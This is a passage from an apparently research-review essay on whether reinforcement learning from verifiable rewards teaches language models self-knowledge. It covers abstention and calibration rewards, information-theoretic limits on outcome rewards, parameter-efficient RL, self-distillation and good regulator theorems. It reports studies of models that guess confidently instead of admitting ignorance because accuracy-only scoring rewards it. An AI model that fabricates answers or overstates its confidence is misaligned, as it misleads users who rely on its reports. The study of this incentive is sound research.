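| 3 | 75% | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | 0 | 0 |

A model that cannot tell the easy half of the questions from the hard half can still either answer everything or decline everything, whichever scores better. Telling the halves apart adds 0.4 points per question at L = 1, 0.3 at L = 3, and nothing at L = 9, where even the easy half is not worth attempting. A harsher penalty for errors therefore does not always increase the pressure for self-knowledge. In this example, the pressure is greatest when answering everything and declining everything earn the same score.

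Most RLVR uses L = 0, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why finished models still make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They compare models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure.

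The paper mainly criticizes how models are evaluated. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if no training reward contains it. Vempala, a co-author, extended the point to training in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, saying that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error.

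*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, tested whether models adjust when the prompt states the scoring. Four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions under penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The models could act on their uncertainty to some extent, but they were far too confident for the stated penalties.

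The objection is strong against the claim that on-policy training teaches models to admit ignorance, but it does not rule out every kind of self-knowledge. A reward with L = 0 still favors information that helps a model get the answer right, such as knowing which of two methods it can carry out reliably. It does not favor holding back, hedging or stating an accurate confidence, and several groups have found that models' confidence becomes less accurate under it. A penalty for each tool call, like a penalty for errors, would reduce a model's reward when it misjudges its own ability.

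### Scoring an abstention above an error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of scoring in otherwise similar training. The binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention, so its threshold is zero. The ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so its threshold is 50 percent. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another language model judge the answers.

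With the ternary reward, an abstention's advantage before any rescaling is zero minus the group's mean reward. If eight sampled answers include one correct answer, five errors and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of +0.5. If they include five correct answers, one error and two abstentions, the mean is +0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.5. The update thus favors abstaining on questions that the current model gets wrong more often than right.

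For Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents, the results on CRAG were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward reduced correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and errors by 20.1 points. If the model had abstained at random, it would have lost more correct answers than errors, since the binary-reward model answered about 60 percent of questions correctly. The model evidently abstained largely on questions it was likely to get wrong. Across all four test sets, correct answers fell further, from 52.2 to 44.4 percent, while errors fell from 47.7 to 18.8 percent.

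The results don't establish how much of this is knowledge about the model in particular. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary-reward model abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while some of the others gave wrong answers nearly every time. A model could do this by recognizing questions that are hard for language models in general. The difference may not affect the reward, since a model can use any information that predicts its errors to raise its score.

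Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. At scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the confidence thresholds for answering are 25, 50 and 75 percent. The trained models abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions, and errors fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral score of 0 is best, but they judge by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of errors. The neutral reward maximizes exactly that quantity, so its lead is unsurprising. The steady rise in abstentions is more informative, because a higher threshold should lead the models to abstain more often.

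These thresholds assume an accurate grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the model abstained on about 96 percent of questions. One likely reason is that the check rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering had a lower expected reward than abstaining.

Kang and colleagues found the opposite problem with longer texts. They trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A second network, the reward model, estimated these scores. When trained on another model's texts, it greatly overrated made-up facts about obscure subjects. This did not happen when it was trained on graded samples from the base model it was built on, because those samples were mostly false on obscure subjects. The share of true facts in the biographies was 47 percent after supervised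 finetuning, 50 percent after reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on another model's texts, and 59 percent with the one trained on the base model's samples. In the plot summaries, the shares were 45, 54 and 80 percent.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A threshold requires a model to know only whether it is above or below one level of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a probability q that its answer is right, and used the reward

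$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that originated in weather forecasting. It is zero for a forecast that is certain and right, 1 for one that is certain and wrong, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent whatever happens. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score is

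$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Once the model has chosen an answer, p(1 − p) is fixed, so the expected reward is highest when q = p. A model that is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.49 on average with a stated confidence of 70 percent, and 0.40 with a stated confidence of 100 percent. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

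The reward would lose this second property if it used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome instead of the Brier score. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, given with honest confidence, would then earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

This reward creates pressure for self-knowledge whenever the model's success rate varies between questions. A model that can estimate only its overall success rate earns the square of that rate on average, while a model that can estimate its rate on each question earns the average of the squared rates. The difference is the variance of the success rate across questions. For the model with a 90 percent success rate on half the questions and 10 percent on the other half, distinguishing the halves raises the average score from 0.25 to 0.41.

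Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. RLCR and ordinary RLVR reached nearly the same accuracy, 62.1 and 63.0 percent. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR. A model that always states 100 percent confidence and is right 63 percent of the time would also have an error of 0.37. On mathematics problems, the accuracies were again close, and the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR.

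A low calibration error does not by itself show that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 62 percent confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the RLVR model and 0.21 for the RLCR model, so most of the improvement could have come from uniformly lower confidence. But the RLCR model also distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Given one of each, it had more confidence in the right one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent, or chance, for the RLVR model.

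A separate network did almost as well. Damani and colleagues trained a copy of the original pretrained model to judge the RLVR model's answers, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones 66 percent of the time. On mathematics it did better than RLCR, with 78 percent against 67. A separate model with the right training could therefore get the information it needed to judge an answer. On other kinds of questions, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA did better, with 68 percent against 60 or less for the separate judges. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that this was because the RLCR model had to adjust its confidence as its answers improved during training, or because it could use the internal representations that produced the answers.

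### What sampling from the current model adds

The benefit may also depend on training with answers from the current model. Wei and colleagues compared their on-policy ternary-reward training, which uses GRPO, with DPO on a fixed dataset and with a version of DPO that collected new responses after each round. They measured correct answers minus errors, averaged over four test sets. DPO scored −10.1 points with fixed data. With new responses, it reached 12.6 after three rounds but fell to −2.0 after a fourth. The on-policy method scored 25.6. Fresh samples may not account for the whole difference, because DPO and GRPO also use different losses.

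Other results from *TruthRL* suggest why rewards on a model's own answers might help. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the questions that the model never got right. Giving +1 for abstaining on those questions made the ternary reward's results slightly worse, which they attribute to the list going out of date as the model improved. They also used supervised finetuning to teach the model to respond "I don't know" to the marked questions. That model abstained on 91 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, although the original model solved 83 percent of them. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 3 percent and solved 85 percent.

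Labels based on a model's past failures had taught it to decline problems it could solve, so imitation can misrepresent a model's limits even when the data was made for that model. Sampling from the current model keeps the evidence about those limits up to date, but whether training creates pressure to use that evidence depends on which behavior is rewarded. The binary-reward model in *TruthRL* also learned from its own current answers, yet it almost stopped abstaining.

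## The objection that outcome rewards carry too few bits

A reward can favor self-knowledge and still carry too little information for a model to learn it. A model trained on outcome rewards receives one number, usually 0 or 1, after thousands of tokens of reasoning. It might need far more information than that to learn its own habits and limits accurately.

The objection comes from work on training efficiency. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that policy-gradient training yields roughly one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is, while in supervised learning the amount grows with the number of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same count to recent models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition problem, so its rewards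 supplied less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent on a long software task might write a million tokens before it gets a score. Ord estimates that most of pretraining, by contrast, supplies about 3 bits per token. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds, in *bits per sample* (2025), that most episodes yield much less than one bit, because a model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again.

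All three were asking how much a model can learn from a given amount of computation, but their argument also implies that rewards cannot have taught a model much about itself, so any detailed self-knowledge must have come from another stage of training.

### At most one bit per attempt

Let S stand for what the model would need to know to score well but does not, such as the correct answer to a problem. The model writes an attempt y without access to S, so the attempt alone reveals nothing new about S. Only the reward r does. The training program then computes an update g from y and r, and no computation can add information about S that its inputs lacked. In symbols,

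$$I(g;S) \;\le\; I(y,r;S) \;=\; I(r;S \mid y) \;\le\; H(r) \;=\; -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

I(g;S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits g provides about S. H(r) is the entropy of the reward, which measures how uncertain the outcome was beforehand, and p is the model's pass rate. H(r) is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50 percent. At a pass rate of 1 percent, a success provides 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.015, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

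Patel compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answer and gains −log₂ p bits:

| Pass rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

Above 50 percent the order reverses, but by then the model is already good at the task.

One objection is that the gradient has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, so an update must contain more than one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) replies that the attempt already determines the direction of the update, and that the reward determines only how far the parameters move along that direction or against it.

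Sampling several attempts at each problem helps less than one might expect. *sft v rl* proves that when a problem has a single correct answer, the rewards for K attempts carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total. If eight attempts give eight different answers, either one of the eight is correct or none is, which makes nine possible outcomes. The eight rewards carry at most 3.2 bits, and fewer if some of the attempts agree.

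### What a training run could store

A million episodes carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If the pass rate stays at 1 percent, they carry at most 10 kilobytes. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which allows at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning, went through 5.3 million episodes, which allows at most about 660 kilobytes.

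For comparison, a language model's prediction loss on typical training text is around 1 bit per token. A supervised example of 5,000 tokens therefore contains about 5,000 bits, and 200 such examples contain as many bits as a million rewards.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of those 5,000 bits describe the wording. *sft v rl* credits the researcher Ahmad Beirami with a better measure. If a random attempt by the model succeeds with probability α, a correct example supplies log₂(1/α) bits about what makes an answer correct. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, that is about 20 bits. But if developers have to find the example by sampling from the model, they need about a million attempts, so each attempt again yields very little information on average.

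Thinking Machines used the bit count to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs. Their experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two much smaller trained matrices. The rank is the width of those matrices. Even at rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, almost ten times the number of bits in their mathematics run. As predicted, rank 1 matched full finetuning in reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems. In supervised finetuning, LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded its capacity.

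### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters much further with TinyLoRA, which takes the strongest directions in each weight matrix, mixes them through fixed random matrices, and trains only the few numbers that set how much of each mixture to add. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a handful of them can determine an update to weights throughout the network.

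They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. By their main account, the model solved 76 percent of the test problems before training. Afterwards it solved:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The parameters could therefore retain only a small fraction of the information the rewards might have carried.

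The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2 percent, a figure from another team. With that baseline, training 13 parameters would add only 3 or 4 points. The average over six mathematics benchmarks depends less on that baseline. It was 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full finetuning. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full finetuning, and training 196 gave 87 percent.

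Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Their other results fit this explanation. A smaller Qwen model got only 29 percent of its full gain from 16 parameters, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics, so other subjects might need larger updates.

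A smaller model gave less favorable results. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Full finetuning raised its average score from 40.5 to 44.9 percent, but VeRA, an adapter that trains scaling factors around fixed random matrices, raised it only to 40.7. They conclude that reinforcement learning fails below a minimum capacity. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so it may no longer have been able to improve through an easy change of style.

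The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) found that LoRA worked at low ranks but collapsed as the rank increased, while adapters with a different structure stayed stable over a wider range of settings. A run may therefore fail because training is unstable rather than because the adapter has too little capacity.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested how simple the result of reinforcement learning is. They froze the original model and added one vector to the activations at each of several layers. Each vector was the same for every prompt and token. They trained the vectors to imitate a copy of the model that had been through reinforcement learning, and on most tasks the vectors recovered over 85 percent of the copy's gain. Near the output, a fixed vector did worse, but letting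 its strength vary from token to token helped.

A fixed vector cannot store a separate fact about each kind of question. It can only change how the frozen network uses what it already computes, though the effect may differ between questions. If most of the gain survives this compression, most of it probably did not depend on new, detailed information about the model. But these experiments measured only task scores, so they might not have detected the loss of a self-model that had little effect on those scores.

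### Few bits, but about the task

One reply is that outcome rewards do carry few bits, but all of them are about the task. Pretraining supplies many more bits, but most concern which words a particular author chose. Patel mainly argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient, but concedes that its bits are more valuable because they show directly whether the model can do the job, while internet text is only indirectly related to that. Ord likewise warns that a bit about success is worth more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment, and that an upper limit on the information available does not show how much a model learns.

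Morris and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning separates the useful part of a sample from the rest. Suppose a model sometimes checks its arithmetic and sometimes opens with "Let's see", and only the checking makes success more likely. Attempts with checking will then have higher rewards on average. Over many fresh samples, the updates toward checking add up, while those toward and away from the phrase cancel. A supervised example containing both doesn't show which one matters, so the model learns to imitate both. They propose this as the reason supervised finetuning did worse with few parameters, though their comparison also changed where the text came from.

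Even if every bit is relevant, a few bits can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it. Patel gives the example of an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" by trial and error. It would have to try words from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and nearly every attempt would teach it almost nothing. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already made success reasonably likely. For the same reason, Patel expects reinforcement learning mostly to bring out abilities the model already has.

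For self-models, this suggests a distinction between learning to use information a model already has and building that information from nothing, an inference that none of these works tested. Suppose pretraining has left a million distinguishable signals in a network, and one of them tracks how likely the model is to be right. Picking out that signal takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Setting the confidence level below which the model should decline to answer, to the nearest percentage point, takes about 7 more. Gradient updates would use far more than 27 rewards to do this, but a run of 100,000 episodes leaves a wide margin.

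Suppose there is no such signal, and the model has to learn separately which of ten million facts it can recall. If it knows about half of them and they follow no pattern, recording which ones it knows takes ten million bits, at least ten times what a million rewards can carry. Rewards also provide no evidence about facts that no training question covers. Coarser self-knowledge, such as success rates for 10,000 kinds of problem, each to the nearest 10 percentage points, would take only about 35,000 bits. The rewards from a million episodes could carry that much, although they also have to teach the task.

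Kang and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, the model also abstained on unfamiliar questions outside the training set. This fits the possibility that requires fewer bits, because a list of individual facts would not have covered those questions, but a general sense of familiarity from pretraining could have. Information of this kind could also come from SFT, so the bit count does not show that it came from pretraining.

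### A signal at every token

The one-bit limit comes from the form of the reward and would not apply if the model received more detailed feedback on its own attempts. *sft v rl* shows that a separate right-or-wrong score for each token could carry up to one bit per token. Scoring each step well is difficult, but two methods get a signal at every token from a language model's own predictions.

One of them is the subject of *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines. A student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The advantage of token y_t is

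$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.8 and the update makes that token less likely. If both give the token the same probability, the advantage is zero. The training is still on-policy, but each attempt provides thousands of comparisons instead of one score.

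Lu and Thinking Machines measured the benefit by first training a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. They then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model, which reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. They attribute the difference to search, since a student can copy a strategy that its teacher had to find by chance during reinforcement learning.

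On-policy distillation provides more bits than outcome rewards, but it may create less pressure for a model to predict itself. The case for self-prediction relied on a step's value depending on what the model will do afterwards. This method leaves out that dependence. For simplicity, the team let each token's update depend only on the comparison at that token, ignoring its effect on later ones, and they report that including later tokens did not improve performance. The student's target at each point is therefore whatever the teacher would write next, even if the student could not carry out the rest of the teacher's plan.

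*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes the other method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which does not need a stronger teacher. When a program fails, the environment often returns feedback besides the zero reward, such as an error message with the line number and the input that caused the crash. SDPO puts this feedback into the model's context and has the same model reassess its original attempt. The advantage has the same form as in on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the same model with the feedback in its context. In one example, a model wrote a function listing the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in its context, the model lowered the probability of the part of the code that included n.

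On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 percent before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averages the token-level advantages into one number per attempt. It did worse than the full method but still better than GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even without a separate signal for each token.

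SDPO also works when the environment returns only a score. The model then reassesses a failed attempt with one of its own successful attempts in context. Across tests in science and tool use, SDPO reached 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 66.6 percent for GRPO. The signal is dense, but the information about the correct answer still comes from ordinary rewards, so the bound on that information still applies. The additional guidance comes from the model's ability to compare the two attempts and identify where the failed one went wrong.

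More detailed feedback helps to the extent that the model can already use it. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) measured how much extra material in the context improved a model's accuracy before any training. Across six kinds of material, this initial gain correlated at 0.97 with Qwen3-8B's eventual improvement.

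SDPO could also reintroduce the mismatch that Schulman and Goldberg saw in imitation. The model sees the error message or a correct solution when it acts as teacher, but not when it acts as student. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities might make it sound sure of things it had no way to know. Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO's answers were much shorter than GRPO's and contained fewer phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which they interpret as more efficient reasoning. SDPO's higher accuracy supports that interpretation, but it does not show whether the model became better at judging when it might be wrong.

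### What fits within the bound

The proof of the one-bit limit concerns information about S, which the model lacks. Facts about the model's own behavior, such as a tendency to skip steps, already follow from its parameters, and its attempts contain many examples of that behavior. The one-bit limit therefore does not restrict how much the model could come to represent about its own behavior.

But policy-gradient training makes little direct use of this material. Without weighting by the advantage, the average update over the model's own outputs would be exactly zero, so unscored attempts would push the parameters in random directions, not toward better prediction of what the model will write. Which of these facts the model learns to use therefore has to depend on the rewards, even though the facts themselves can come from elsewhere.

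The bound does apply to learning which problems are within the model's reach, because that depends on the correct answers as well as on the model's behavior. A model cannot learn a long list of unrelated strengths and weaknesses from a few thousand right-or-wrong scores. A problem that it always fails provides no bits, which makes rare successes important. If a model has such a list after a short run, most of it must have come from somewhere other than the rewards.

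A small change to a model could still have wide effects. Rewards could teach a model to rely more on an estimate it already makes of its chances of success, or to change the threshold at which it acts on that estimate. Training a single vector can make a model better at detecting changes that researchers make to its activations. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce narrow improvements because it supplies so little information, which suggests that self-knowledge learned from mathematics rewards might not extend to other subjects. But the model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence could distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent on other kinds of questions. If training had connected the model's stated confidence to a signal that was already general, it would not have needed separate rewards for each subject.

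Having so few bits available may also favor simple habits over self-knowledge. Always taking route B in the two-route example requires very little information to learn, and once the model does this, self-knowledge would increase its reward by less.

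## The objection that a policy can improve without modeling itself

Another objection also rests on the habit of always taking route B, and it would apply even if rewards carried plenty of information. The policy gradient has no term that compares the network's predictions about itself with what it then does, so a model can learn to act in a way that suits its abilities without representing them.

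Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as carving "cognitive grooves" into an agent. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the subroutines that recognize trash, seek it out and put it away. Likewise, rewarding correct algebra strengthens whatever computation produced it. That computation could be a fixed habit, but it could also be an estimate of the model's own reliability, if the network already had one and used it in its successful attempts. So reward might still produce a self-model, even though the objection shows that it does not require one.

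### Different mechanisms with the same reward

Suppose a model is trained on four types of problem, such as averages and unit conversions, and can solve each by long division or by a method that takes more steps but avoids it. The model gets the right answer 40 percent of the time with long division and 70 percent of the time with the alternative. It initially chooses long division in 80 percent of cases, as human authors do, and on-policy training shifts it to the alternative on all four types.

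The model could have learned this as a separate habit for each type of problem, or as a general tendency to avoid long division. Or it could have learned to estimate how reliable its division is and compare that with its reliability on the longer method. Only the third mechanism represents anything about the model's abilities, but all three score 70 percent on the training problems, so the rewards there cannot favor one over another.

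Their scores differ once something changes. For example, if a table of habits has no entry for a new type of problem, the model presumably falls back on its original preference for division.

| | Table of habits | Aversion to division | Reliability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four trained types | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| New type, longer method right 70% of the time | 46% | 70% | 70% |
| New type, longer method right 20% of the time | 36% | 20% | 40% |
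| Trained types, after division improves to 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the model improved by practicing division separately, without any reward for choosing a method, and that its estimate stayed accurate as it improved. An estimate stored as a fixed number would become outdated, as the habits do.

### Whether one shared variable is cheaper

One reply is that real training covers thousands of types of problem, and a network can learn one shared variable more easily than thousands of separate habits. Let b be the probability that the model chooses the longer method, and let a parameter z set it through b = σ(z). For one type of problem, the average reward J changes with z at the rate

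$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = b(1-b)\,(Q_{\text{longer}} - Q_{\text{division}})$$

where each Q is the success rate of that method. At the start of training this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048. In a table of habits, each type has its own z, which changes only when a problem of that type comes up. If one z controls the choice for 1,000 equally common types, every problem pushes it in the same direction, and it changes 1,000 times as fast. Sharing also needs less information, since 1,000 independent choices between two methods take up to 1,000 bits and one shared choice takes a single bit.

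This is a good argument for sharing, but a general tendency to avoid division saves as much as a reliability estimate does. The estimate gets more reward only if the training problems include some where avoiding division is the wrong choice, such as the type where the longer method works 20 percent of the time. If there are few such problems, the network could learn them as exceptions. The pressure toward an estimate should therefore grow with the number and variety of problems for which the better method depends on how reliable the model is.

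Kang and colleagues saw abstentions on new questions, which fits a mechanism shared across questions better than a separate habit for each one. But that mechanism might be a general tendency to abstain when names look rare, which doesn't require the model to estimate its own accuracy.

### The good regulator theorem

Another reply comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. If that were true without qualification, a network that managed its own problem-solving well would have to model itself.

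In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system produces events s with fixed frequencies, a regulator responds to each with r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the event, r = h(s). They call this regulator a model because its responses are the system's events "seen through" h.

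To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event in ways that led to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by shifting probability toward whichever outcome was more common overall, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the result.

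But the function h can be trivial. Suppose rain affects the water level in a tank only when the lid is open. A regulator that always keeps the lid shut makes the level predictable, so by this definition it is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem allows such constant responses. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that only copies its input also qualifies as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. A policy that always takes the longer method resembles the regulator that keeps the lid shut, so the theorem does not show that habits are insufficient.

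Wentworth proves a stronger version, in which the regulator receives some information about the system, stores part of it, and only later learns which task it must perform. Suppose the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. If the regulator also decides optimally and stores as little as possible, its memory must contain exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it observed.

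A regulator that has to handle an unknown future task must keep all the information that might matter, which makes the argument from generalization precise. This leads to a self-model only if the unknown state includes the model's own reliability and later tasks depend on that reliability. Training also doesn't guarantee optimal decisions, and a network with billions of parameters may have room for many redundant habits.

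In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefine "model" so that every good regulator has one. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as input arrives. The beliefs may be trivial, and attributing them is partly the observer's choice. The result extends to systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its temperature steady, but even then the beliefs are about the environment.

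### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues prove something more specific about agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its rules do not change. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

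$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever works 70 percent of the time. The agent must either press a left button and then have the lever work at most r times in ten pulls, or press a right button and have it work more than r times. With r = 6, the right button is better and succeeds 65 percent of the time. With r = 7, the left button is better and succeeds 62 percent of the time. If the agent switches buttons between 6 and 7, its choices show that the lever works about 70 percent of the time. For goals of up to 101 steps and δ of 10 percent, the formula limits the error to about 7 percentage points.

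The theorem does not cover agents that fail some goals completely, but in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered P accurately on average from such agents. The theorem does require goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about P.

The recovered model does not have to include the agent. It describes what the environment does after a given action, not which action the agent tends to choose or how often it chooses badly. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's policy encodes this information, but that the proof does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

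For a language model, the answer depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, its immediate effect is usually just that the token appears in the text. The recovered model then leaves out a 40 percent success rate at long division, because that is a fact about the policy. If a whole attempt at division is one action, the success rate is part of what the agent has to know about its environment. But goals like those with the lever would not measure that rate well, because the language model could win a bet on its own failure by making mistakes on purpose.

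Later theorems relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state, but the model an observer can recover still describes how the environment responds to actions. The theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) require good performance only on average. They imply that an agent must distinguish two situations if they call for opposite choices and the tasks test that difference often enough. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

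Nayebi also uses a bet that would suit a model's abilities better. The agent can bet on an event with probability p or take a lottery that wins with known probability λ. It should bet on the event when p is greater than λ, so the value of λ at which it switches reveals p. With ten evenly spaced values of λ and no wrong choices, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

In Nayebi's theorem, the event follows a prescribed series of actions, but the same algebra holds if the event is the model solving a problem in its own way. A model that chose well between attempting problems and taking lotteries with many different odds would therefore have to contain a recoverable estimate of its own success rate. Ordinary RLVR offers no such lotteries. The closest equivalent is a choice between methods, where the longer method acts as a lottery that wins 70 percent of the time. If that is the only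 alternative, we can infer from a good policy only that division works less than 70 percent of the time, and a habit of choosing the longer method is enough to produce that policy.

### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Theorems about what an agent must contain do not establish what training will produce. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for simulating the game. Its memory had the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

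They trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The correct answers depend on the agent's own later moves. Probes that read the 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out much of this itself.

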